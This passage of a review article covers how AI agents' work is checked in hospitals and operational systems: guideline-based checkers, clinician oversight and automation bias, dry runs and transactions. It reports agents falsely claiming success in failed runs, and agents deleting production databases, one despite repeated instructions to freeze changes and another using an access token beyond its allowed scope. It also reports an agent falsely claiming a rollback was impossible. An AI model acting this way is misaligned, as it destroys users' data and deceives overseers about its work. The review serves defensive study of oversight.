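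People may also be worse at noticing omissions than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught both about equally often. But Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found a large gap when 800 online participants judged a model's explanations of moral verdicts. Participants reported an error in 39% of explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 16% of sound explanations. These participants weren't clinicians, and the task was very different, so it remains unclear whether a doctor would notice what an AI scribe left out.

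### Checking a diagnosis against guidelines

A checker can also draw specific questions from clinical guidelines. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) describes GLEAN, a checker that uses these guidelines to estimate how likely an agent's diagnosis is to be right.

GLEAN retrieves guidelines for the diagnosis that the agent reached. For each step of the trajectory, such as a physical examination or a scan, it asks a language model whether the step fits the guideline. The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" give a rating s between 0 and 1. GLEAN converts each rating to log-odds and adds them up, halving the weight of a step each time a later one arrives:

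S = Σₜ 0.5^(T − t) × log(sₜ / (1 − sₜ))

where T is the number of steps. Suppose the patient's history fits the guideline well (0.9), the physical examination doesn't (0.3), and the scan does (0.8). The sum is 0.25 × 2.20 + 0.5 × (−0.85) + 1.39, or about 1.5, which favors the diagnosis. A small statistical model, fitted on 100 trajectories with known outcomes, turns this sum into a probability. If the result is too uncertain, GLEAN consults another guideline and tests whether the steps fit a competing diagnosis just as well.

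The researchers tested GLEAN on patients with one of three abdominal diseases, using diagnoses that agents had reached themselves, half of them wrong. They measured the probability that a checker scores a correct diagnosis higher than a wrong one (the AUROC), which is 0.5 for random guessing. With the larger of two models, an ordinary LLM checker had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the disease, and GLEAN with its extra checks had one of 0.91 to 0.99.

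The content of the guidelines accounts for much of this improvement. In a simpler version with the smaller model, the score was 0.86 with the full text of a guideline, 0.76 with a short abstract and 0.63 with an empty placeholder. GLEAN used the same model as the agent in these tests, so the improvement came from better evidence and a better procedure, not from a checker with different training. This supports the earlier argument that independent evidence can be more useful than a second model.

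GLEAN can't replace a check on orders. The dose can be wrong even when the diagnosis is correct, and guidelines can be out of date. GLEAN's probabilities come from a test in which half the diagnoses were wrong, so a hospital with a more accurate agent would probably have to refit the final step. Three clinicians reviewed 50 trajectories with GLEAN's scores and rated its usefulness at 4.67 out of 5, but the researchers didn't report whether the scores helped the clinicians find more errors.

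### Planted errors and an agent's own

A checker may find planted errors more easily than the errors an agent makes by itself, partly because of how the originals are chosen. The agents in Ghafouri's study passed the benchmark's grader in fewer than half of their runs, and only successful runs could become originals. Except for those in the scripted solutions, the planted errors are therefore in tasks the agents could do, while the agents' own errors are concentrated in tasks they couldn't.

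A planted error sits in an otherwise sound trajectory, whereas an agent that confuses two patients on its own may go on to read the wrong patient's results, choose a dose that fits them and write a consistent summary. Editing a run can also leave clues. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded one amount but its reply, copied from the original run, gave another. When a model drove the agent, its replies gave the amount it had refunded.

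Mohammadi compared planted errors with errors the agent made on its own, on a small scale. A checker that could see every step flagged 44 of 50 planted errors in which the agent stopped too early. In 60 runs driven by a language model, the agent made errors in 13, all of this type, and the checker flagged only 6. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded like a solution. None of the planted errors included such a reply. The agent and the checker used the same model, so shared errors may also explain part of the difference.

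*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined many more natural errors of this kind, in which agents claimed to have finished a task and hadn't. It tested five LLM judges with five prompts. No combination achieved an AUROC above 0.65 on 9,876 trajectories from one benchmark, and the judges reached only 0.54 on a second. The judges relied on signs such as a confident closing message. Ghafouri's checkers achieved 0.81 to 0.94 on planted errors of all types, although her tasks were different and often shorter. In Advani's study, simple statistical detectors based on word frequencies did much better than the judges, at 0.83 and 0.95, so the trajectories contained usable evidence. But these detectors had to learn from examples in each setting, so a hospital would need a collection of its own agent's failures to train one.

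Making planted errors more realistic may not fully solve the problem. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on planted arithmetic errors didn't teach models to correct themselves, although the errors closely matched the models' own. Software engineers have long planted faults in programs to evaluate their tests, but they disagree about how well these faults represent real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites an early comparison that found planted and real faults quite similar, and a later one that concluded planted faults may be a poor substitute for real ones.

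Real errors aren't always harder to detect than planted ones. Fox and colleagues ran their two methods on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, using the thresholds they had set on planted omissions. The longer procedure flagged 52% of notes with a confirmed omission, up from 25% in the planted test, and the single prompt flagged 85%, up from 37%. But false-alarm rates rose to 22% for the longer procedure and 44% for the single prompt, because real notes leave out far more than one fact. Some of those alarms may have been justified, since the earlier review that cleared the notes could have missed omissions. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, it flagged 32% of notes with a confirmed omission and 5% of the others.

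## Studies of clinicians and AI checking each other's work

An AI system in a hospital usually works alongside people, and the combination can do better or worse than either alone. Researchers have studied both models that check clinicians' decisions for mistakes and clinicians who check a model's output before anyone relies on it. A doctor who approves an AI agent's potassium order is doing the second kind of check, but most of the controlled studies are of the first. Their results may not apply to the second, because a doctor who chose a dose herself has already thought about the patient, while a doctor who approves an agent's dose may not have.

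### Models that help pharmacists review prescriptions

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave six pharmacists in Singapore invented but complicated patient cases, typically with 13 drug orders each. The 40 cases covered 16 specialties and contained 91 prescribing errors. Each pharmacist reviewed seven or eight cases with a model's comments and a different seven or eight without them, in random order. An answer counted as correct only if it named the right drug and problem and proposed an acceptable remedy.

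The pharmacists correctly identified 46% of the errors on their own and 61% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model alone identified 51%. With the model, pharmacists found 66% of the errors that could have caused serious harm, about one and a half times their unaided rate. But the differences between the three arrangements weren't statistically significant (p = 0.38). The errors came from reports that pharmacists had filed, so the sample probably underrepresents errors that pharmacists habitually miss, where a model might help most.

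For dosing errors, the pharmacists' accuracy fell from 52% to 43% when they used the model. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between hospitals and that the model's general training may not have matched local guidelines. They compare the result with a study in which inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists less accurate. The experiment was small, so the drop could be noise, but it suggests leaving doses to fixed rules where a hospital can write them.

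*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit at a Shanghai hospital. The study used 213 real prescriptions and two junior pharmacists with one or two years of experience. One pharmacist reviewed each prescription unaided, and the other reviewed it with warnings from Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model on the hospital's own server. They swapped roles after a two-week break. A program looked up each drug by its code and gave the model the official package insert, which cut the number of prescriptions for which the model made an invented or wrong statement from 42 to 10.

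Senior pharmacists who hadn't seen any of these results judged 62 of the prescriptions faulty, mostly because the drug didn't suit the recorded diagnosis.

| Reviewer | Faulty prescriptions found, out of 62 | Sound prescriptions flagged, out of 151 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 (55%) | 9 | 82.6% |
| Model alone | 62 (100%) | 15 | 93.0% |
| Pharmacist with model | 61 (98%) | 5 | 97.2% |

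The pharmacists also took about half as long with the model, 1.12 minutes per prescription instead of 2.33, not counting the 15 to 30 seconds the model needed beforehand.

Nearly all the extra detection came from the model. The pharmacists contributed by dismissing 10 of its 15 false alarms, but they also dismissed one real error. They rejected only prescriptions the model had flagged. They could add problems of their own, but by the experts' standard the model had missed none. The study therefore can't show whether a pharmacist would notice a faulty prescription that the model had passed.

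*Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five models on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The models found between 45% and 70% of 270 known problems, and GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, scored lowest. The models were good at spotting unsuitable dosage forms and bad at spotting drugs that didn't match the diagnosis.

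Suppose a model finds 70% of faulty prescriptions and a pharmacist finds 55%, as Liu's did unaided. If she reviews every prescription with her usual care and her misses are unrelated to the model's, together they find

1 − 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.865

or about 87%. If she looks only at the ones the model flagged, they can't find more than 70%. Liu and colleagues warn of exactly this habit, since part of the time saving came from having the suspect prescriptions picked out in advance. They recommend regular audits of prescriptions that the model didn't flag.

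The study's results have other limits. The sample contained no dangerous drug interactions, and the model checked each prescription without information about the patient's allergies, kidney function or earlier drugs. About 80% of the model's warnings were right, but almost a third of the prescriptions were faulty. Liu and colleagues calculate that only 35% of warnings would be right if 5% of prescriptions were faulty.

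### The Penda Health safety net

The largest studies of AI checking clinicians come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the visit record to GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the drug list. A green mark means the model found no concern. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red alert covers the screen until she acknowledges it. She can then change her decision or keep it.

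*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits in 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given an AI decision support tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians who didn't know about the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That is about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits, which implies that the physicians found diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits without the tool. The same calculation implies treatment errors in more than half of those visits.

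Those rates are so high partly because the raters had only the written record and counted omissions such as a missing follow-up plan. A tool that prompts clinicians to write more will improve the record, so some of the improvement may have been in documentation rather than care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits, it found larger benefits than the physicians had, with 22% fewer treatment errors. This might be because two models from the same company have similar biases, which is a reason to keep human raters in such studies.

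The tool had little effect on behavior at first. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert still unresolved, and ran the model silently for clinicians without access so it could count theirs too. After a month, the clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer unresolved than those who didn't, although Penda judged the alerts to be generally good. Some clinicians were writing up visits after the patient had gone to collect the drugs. Penda coached them to write during the visit, appointed colleagues to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how they each compared with the others. The unresolved share then fell substantially.

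A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients did better. It randomized 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment counted as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

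The trial therefore didn't show that the tool prevents treatment failures, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had planned for failures to fall by half, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. They report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher in the AI group, in line with the first study. Antibiotic prescribing for fever didn't change.

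Physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Penda's clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the clinician's action was justified in just 28.4% of cases. Alert fatigue from useless warnings can't be the only reason the clinicians didn't follow more of the advice. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, and the clinicians may have had practical reasons that the record didn't show.

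Letting clinicians overrule an alert makes sense when they may know more than the model, but a check on an AI agent can be binding.

### Doctors who check AI-written summaries

Discharge summaries are the most studied case of people checking AI in hospitals. A patient's other doctors use the summary to learn what happened during the stay, and a mistake in it can lead to a wrong prescription weeks later. Stanford researchers built MedAgentBrief, a tool based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that drafted the summaries overnight. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes how the model writes a first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note, then goes through the remaining notes in date order and tags each new statement with its source. A final pass checks for unsupported claims and turns the tags into citations.

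For ten weeks in 2025, an AI tool emailed the 11 doctors on one ward a new draft discharge summary for every patient each morning. It wrote 1,274 drafts across 384 discharges, and the doctors used its text in 219 (57%) of the final summaries. They gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in 2. They thought 88 of the 100 could have done no harm even without editing.

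Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes one draft with an omission that looked more serious. The draft reported a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had finished a nine-day course and was taking the tablets to prevent an unrelated problem. The doctor thought this omission was likely to cause moderate harm, though independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, other omissions involved plans for stable chronic conditions or diagnostic doubts that the draft didn't fully convey.

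These figures cover only the errors doctors noticed, and nobody knows how many they missed. A doctor who doesn't spot an omission will report that the draft is complete. The sample is also skewed towards drafts the doctors liked, because they rated 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of the ones they didn't. The pilot gives good evidence that doctors found the drafts useful, but weak evidence about how well they checked them.

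The doctors also overestimated how much time they saved. They believed it was more than ten minutes per summary, but the system's logs showed a saving of three minutes at most, which wasn't statistically significant. Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a four-point scale, in a small group with no control ward. The researchers think that revising a draft felt easier than writing one. That helps tired doctors, but revising may feel easier partly because they do less of the thinking that would have exposed a mistake.

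*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an experiment at NYU Langone Health in which residents (doctors in specialist training) edited summaries of 100 hospital admissions, some written by AI and some by physicians. The residents changed a smaller share of the AI text. Senior doctors then reviewed the edited notes and found more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts, which suggests that the residents corrected the AI drafts less well. However, the residents worked under an artificial time limit and might have caught more errors on a normal day.

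Smaller studies confirm that AI summaries contain many problems for clinicians to catch. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of AI summaries, and the tool didn't clearly reduce their mental workload. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analysed 147 comments from ten physicians and found more complaints about missing or confusing information than about invented content. But one summary changed the narrowing of a patient's heart valve from "moderate" to "severe", which could lead a doctor towards the wrong treatment.

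Careful checking can use up the time an AI draft was meant to save. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a randomized pilot at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 physicians wrote documents for six simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner than those who started from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance, but took longer on referral letters.

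### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. It can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't mention it. To measure it, researchers need to know how similar clinicians handle the same cases without the machine. If doctors approve a wrong dose in 30% of cases when an AI proposes it, but would choose that dose in only 5% of cases on their own, the AI has raised the error rate by 25 percentage points.

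Liu's study allows a rough estimate for one half of the problem, because each prescription had an aided and an unaided review. The aided pharmacists accepted five of the model's false alarms. When the experts looked at those five prescriptions again, they decided that three were faulty after all, and the unaided pharmacists had also rejected those three. The aided pharmacists wrongly rejected the other two, which the unaided pharmacists correctly approved. Two cases in 213 is very few. But these pharmacists were judging warnings, each shown beside the relevant passage of the package insert, and it is probably easier to dismiss a wrong warning than to notice a wrong statement in a fluent summary.

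At Penda, clinicians more often made the opposite mistake and ignored good advice. A hospital can't assume that its staff trust AI too much or too little in general. To follow the Penda tool's advice, clinicians had to undo a decision they had already made and perhaps explained to the patient, whereas approving a decision on an approval screen takes a single click.

This makes it important whether clinicians make their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's. Penda's clinicians entered a diagnosis before the model commented, so they could compare its advice with their own view. A hospital could do the same for an agent's riskiest orders by having the doctor enter a dose before seeing the agent's. Approval would then resemble the independent double check that nurses are supposed to do, but it would take about as long as ordering the drug by hand. That is hard to justify for every order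 and easier for a few dangerous drugs. None of these studies directly compared judging before seeing the AI's answer with judging after.

What the screen shows also affects the review, but showing more doesn't always help. Citations like MedAgentBrief's let a doctor open the note behind a statement, which helps with invented or distorted facts. They can't help with omissions, the most common error in the Stanford pilot, because a missing sentence has no citation. A citation can also make a false statement look supported, as when the agents in the Charité experiment cited the misleading document itself.

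Explanations of the AI's reasoning carry a similar risk. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians compared the reasoning of a model that could look up outside information with that of one that couldn't. They preferred the first in 84% of 315 cases. In one case, that model searched the guidelines and corrected its first plan, which was unsafe because the patient's asthma was poorly controlled. A doctor would reasonably want to see that correction, but the preference measures trust, which is useful only if it falls when the model is wrong.

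The agent's error rate also affects how people check it. A doctor who finds a mistake in every fifth draft has a reason to keep reading closely. After hundreds of correct orders in a row, she has good grounds to expect that the next one is correct as well. Suppose an agent places 10,000 orders, 5% of them wrong, and doctors miss 20% of the wrong ones. The number that get through is

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 100

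Now suppose that a better agent gets only 1% wrong, but the doctors relax and miss 80% of those:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 80

The agent has become five times as accurate, but patients receive only a fifth fewer wrong orders. The miss rates are invented, so a hospital would need to measure its own. It could mix a few known errors into ordinary drafts and orders in a training copy of its record system, much as the Lausanne exercise did with morphine. The errors should be rare enough to resemble real work, so each doctor would have to review many cases. Some errors should be omissions, and some doctors should handle the same cases without the AI for comparison.

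### What the law asks of human review

Regulators don't all treat these tools as medical devices. Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's device regulator decided AI Consult fell outside its remit. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026.

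The exemption is for software that recommends something and leaves the decision to a professional. The maker of an agent that places a potassium order before anyone reads it couldn't rely on this exemption. The exemption doesn't establish what kind of human review such an agent would need, because it only helps determine which software the FDA regulates as a device.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must match the system's risk and autonomy. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027,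 or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each clinical action in advance, so an agent that acts first could in principle comply if staff can notice and reverse its mistakes in time. That may be realistic for a wrongly booked appointment, but staff would have to catch a wrong potassium order before a nurse gives the dose.

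## Checks and recovery in operational systems

Besides booking appointments wrongly, AI agents can make mistakes when they change insurance claims, support tickets, staff schedules and server settings. KFF's *What Should Health Care Do About AI’s Lack of Guardrails?* (2026) notes that hospitals already use such systems for billing and scheduling. Software engineers made risky changes to live databases long before AI agents existed, and they developed ways to rehearse a change and undo it afterwards, both of which are much harder to do with a patient.

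### Merging two appointments

Suppose patient P001 has two cardiology appointments on 12 November. A clerk booked A17 for 09:00 when the referral arrived. A colleague booked A23 for 09:20 after the patient phoned, and added a note that she needs an interpreter. An agent that merges duplicates should copy the note to A17 and cancel A23. It might instead lose the note or cancel both appointments. It might also merge two appointments that are both needed, such as a heart scan at 09:00 and a consultation about it at 09:20.

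A **dry run** calculates the change and displays it without making it:

```
DRY RUN: no data changed

A17   P001   cardiology   12 Nov 09:00
      note:     (empty)  →  "interpreter needed"

A23   P001   cardiology   12 Nov 09:20
      status:   booked   →  cancelled

Records to change: 2
```

The total at the bottom is useful when the agent works through a long list. If the clinic expects about 40 merges and the dry run lists 4,000 cancellations, staff can tell that something is wrong without reading every line. The program that will make the change, not the agent, should produce this display.

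The dry run also has to finish before the change starts. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a safety test for agents in shared workspaces, describes a case in which the user told Claude Opus 5 to use a prepared program. The agent started the program and a detailed inspection of its code in the same step. By the time the agent warned the user, the program had downloaded and run a script from elsewhere. The agent still got full marks for the task.

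A **staging copy** is a second database where the agent can carry out the whole merge. A program then tests the result, such as by checking that every patient who had a cardiology appointment still has one. Copying a large database can be slow, but some systems don't need a full copy. Neon, a database company, describes a "branch" that reproduces the database as it was at a chosen moment and keeps all reads and writes away from the live data. The hospital would have to disconnect the staging copy from its text-message service, or the trial merge could send real cancellations to patients.

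A **transaction** groups several changes so that the database makes all of them or none. For the merge, it could look like this:

```
BEGIN

UPDATE appointments SET note = 'interpreter needed'
  WHERE id = 'A17' AND patient = 'P001' AND status = 'booked'

UPDATE appointments SET status = 'cancelled'
  WHERE id = 'A23' AND patient = 'P001' AND status = 'booked'

IF each update changed exactly 1 row   → COMMIT
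OTHERWISE                              → ROLLBACK
```

If a clerk notices the duplicate and cancels A17 by hand just before the agent acts, the first update matches no booked appointment with that number and changes nothing. The program then rolls back the transaction, and A23 stays booked. Without the transaction, the agent would cancel A23 too, and the patient would have no appointment.

The program can roll back the merge only until it commits. To reverse the merge later, the program needs a log of the old values, and it should mark A23 as cancelled instead of deleting it. Restoring last night's backup would also bring A23 back, but it would erase every booking made since.

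**Approval for irreversible steps** limits human review to the changes that need it. Copying the note is easy to reverse, and so is cancelling A23 while the clinic keeps the 09:20 slot free, but texting the patient or giving her slot to someone else is not. The agent could therefore complete the merge alone, while a scheduler approves the texts and the release of slots in one batch later that day.

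The last step is a **read-back** after the commit, which should show A17 booked with the interpreter note, A23 cancelled, and exactly one cardiology appointment for P001 that day. As with the 400 mEq potassium order, the read-back wouldn't reveal a wrong decision, such as merging a scan with a consultation. Catching that mistake requires other evidence, such as the type of each appointment.

### Checking an action against a fixed target

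The conditions in the transaction's WHERE lines help ensure that a change is made in the right place. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, September 2026) measured how much such checks help when agents run commands and edit files.

Althoubi fixed the correct effect of each action before anything ran, so every trial had one of three outcomes. In a success, the action had the intended effect. In a clean failure, the check refused the action or the action didn't take effect, and the agent could try again. In a silent failure, the action had the wrong effect and nothing reported an error. He used two measures:

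safety = 1 − (silent failures / actions let through)

applicability = correct actions let through / all proposed actions

Suppose an agent proposes 100 merges and a check lets 80 through, of which 76 are right and 4 are silently wrong. The check's safety is 95% (76 of 80) and its applicability is 76% (76 of 100). A stricter check would usually raise safety and lower applicability.

The first experiment used 9,930 commands for 482 software tools. A fifth of the commands were valid. The rest were split equally among four faults: a tool that didn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option, and an invalid short option. The checker tested the syntax, looked for the tool on the computer, and compared the options with the tool's help pages. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones, usually taking less than three milliseconds per command.

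All the false alarms came from the check on options, because the checker had failed to extract some valid options from the help pages. The syntax and tool checks raised no false alarms and caught half of the errors, because the test was designed so that syntax and tool errors made up half of the invalid commands. Althoubi also let the checker withhold judgment on one ambiguous style of option, which cut false alarms to 7.0% without missing any more errors. But none of the planted errors used that style, so the test couldn't have shown whether the change would cause the checker to miss some.

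The second experiment is closer to the appointment problem. It used 640 edits to 224 program files, and changed many of the files after an agent would have read them but before the edit arrived. An edit can identify its place by line number or by quoting the text it should replace.

| How the edit finds its place | Correct after the file changed | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
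| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quoted text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

If someone has added a line near the top of the file, an instruction to "replace lines 40 to 52" overwrites the wrong lines without an error message. An edit that quotes the text it replaces fails without changing the file if that text no longer matches. Edits that identified a function by its name changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time, even in unaltered files, because several functions shared a name.

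An instruction to "cancel the second appointment on the list" can cancel the wrong one if a clerk books an earlier visit in the meantime. "Cancel the appointment for John Smith" doesn't depend on the order of the list, but it could match more than one appointment. A safer request gives the appointment's number and repeats the patient, clinic and time, and the program refuses the request if any of those details has changed.

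Closest-match editing's rate of silent failures rose from 2.3% to 39% when an edit had to change several places in a file. Althoubi's remedy accepts an approximate match only if it is very similar to the quoted text and clearly better than the next-best match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but on altered files it completed only about 51% of single-place edits, compared with 98% for closest matching. A scheduling office could probably accept this lower completion rate, since a refused merge takes a clerk a minute or two to handle.

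These results come from synthetic faults on one computer. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real language model, all of them valid, so the study doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes. He suggests extending the method to database writes but didn't test any. His checks establish only that an action will do what it specifies, so they would let an agent cancel the intended A23 for the wrong reason.

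Althoubi points out that a rollback doesn't help with silent failures, because it begins only when someone or something detects an error. The transaction above, for example, rolls back if an update changes no rows, but not if the update cancels an appointment that only looked like a duplicate.

### Claims of success that the system doesn't support

An agent may also report a change that never happened. The Charité team found many serious errors in agents' completion reports, and Advani measured how common false claims of success are in two collections of simulated tasks. In the first, agents served customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and in the second, AppWorld, they used personal apps for email, payments, shopping and music.

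| Setting | Failed runs examined | Share in which the agent claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Shop | 895 | 47% |
| Telephone company | 442 | 3% |
| Personal apps | 1,879 | 76% |

These figures are shares of the failures. False claims occurred in about 10% of all runs for the airline and the shop and 0.4% for the telephone company. The figure for personal apps comes from older models and from only two of four agent designs, because the other two reported success whenever they finished. Advani also left out runs in which the agent stopped without reporting a result.

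For the customer-service tasks, a program classified each failure by phrases in the closing message, such as "has been processed". People who read 200 of the messages agreed with the program on 91.5% of them. About a fifth of the failures didn't clearly fit either category, so the true shares could be somewhat higher.

The simulated customer at the telephone company could check the state of the system independently, which may explain the low rate there. Agents may make fewer false claims when another party can see the result. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis because it rests on a single setting with 15 false claims, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

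The eight models differed widely in how often they reported success after failing. GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its customer-service failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, the highest rate. Qwen tended to produce long written reasoning about why the change should have worked, without querying the system to check. In the personal apps, a typical false success consisted of many read requests and no write action. A short rule requiring at least one write action before the agent reports a change could catch some of those runs.

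Advani's statistical detector found 72% of the false claims in the customer-service runs when it could send 10% of the runs to a person for review. The best LLM judge found 13% under the same limit. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms. Advani recommends using the detector to choose which runs to review, and checking claims directly against the system's state when the stakes are high.

*VAmoS Bench* (2026) reports a much lower rate for voice agents. A deliberately conservative review of 1,290 failed test criteria found at least 27 clear mismatches (2.1%) between what an agent announced and what its tools had done. The two figures aren't comparable, because many of these criteria didn't involve a completed change, but 10 of the 11 voice agents had at least one such mismatch. *VAmoS Bench* also explains that a read-back can miss violations, because the final state of a database can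 be correct even if the agent disclosed private information or took a prohibited route to get there. If an agent told a stranger on the phone about P001's cardiology visit, the appointments table would look normal, so someone would have to check the trajectory to find the disclosure.

Making agents check their results before they claim success seems to make those claims more reliable. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested this with agents that design 3D parts. When agents produced a part in one attempt, they claimed success in 153 of 156 cases, and 64.1% of those claims were true. In 22 cases, the part looked valid but had the wrong properties. When agents had to measure the part before claiming success, such cases fell to 5 and 96.0% of the claims were true. They also claimed success less often, in about 81% of attempts.

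The requirement mattered as much as the measuring tools. Agents that received the same feedback under an older rule for claiming success produced 14 of these silent failures, and only 67.6% of their claims were true. This suggests that, for the merge, the program should not let the task close until the read-back matches the plan. But it is easier to measure a part's dimensions than to determine whether two appointments are duplicates, so the gain might be smaller.

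### Deleted databases

Several organizations have published accounts of agents that deleted live data. These accounts are useful because they describe which checks were missing, although most come from people with a reputation or product to defend.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an app and had told it eleven times, in capital letters, to stop making changes. Replit's platform had no way to enforce that instruction. The app also used the same database for testing and live data, so the agent's changes were not confined to a staging copy.

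The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible. According to Fortune (2025), SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin recovered the data anyway and said afterwards that he should have challenged the claim. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate test and live databases automatically. Replit's documentation page *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now describes automatic snapshots that include connected databases.

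Press reports quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model writes such an explanation when asked, and the explanation may not match what produced the deletion. The case also can't show how often the agent ignored a freeze, since users who lost nothing had little reason to publicize what happened.

**DataTalks.Club, February 2026.** In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (2026) describes losing two and a half years of students' coursework for a day. He was using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes servers according to a file listing what already exists. That file was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform's dry run listed many servers to create that he already had. He noticed and stopped the agent, but it had already created some duplicates.

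While the agent was removing them, Grigorev gave it an archive from the old computer. He didn't notice that the agent had replaced the current list with the archived one, which included the live course platform. The agent then proposed removing everything on the list with a single command. Grigorev thought this sounded sensible and let it run. The command deleted the production database and the automatic backups he could see. Amazon's support staff found a copy that wasn't visible to him and restored it 24 hours later.

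The dry run had worked the first time, but nobody reviewed one before the deletion. The database also lacked deletion protection, and the visible backups depended on the database they were supposed to protect. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it, which serves as a read-back for the backup. His account isn't enough to establish that reviewing the plan would have prevented the loss, because the first plan was entirely wrong, and a single wrong deletion in a long, otherwise correct plan is much easier to overlook.

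In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a production storage volume belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. PocketOS's founder told reporters that the agent was working in a staging environment when it hit a problem with its credentials, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. Railway's version, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that the agent deleted the volume using an access token it found on the user's machine, which was valid for the whole account.

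Railway's website kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but its API, which the agent used, deleted them immediately. The staging environment gave no protection because the token worked outside it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and begun delaying the deletion of backups.

Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the past few months of data, but Railway says it restored everything. Techzine may have written before the recovery was complete. Published reports of such incidents overrepresent systems without a working undo, because an agent deleting a volume rarely makes the news if the owner restores it an hour later.

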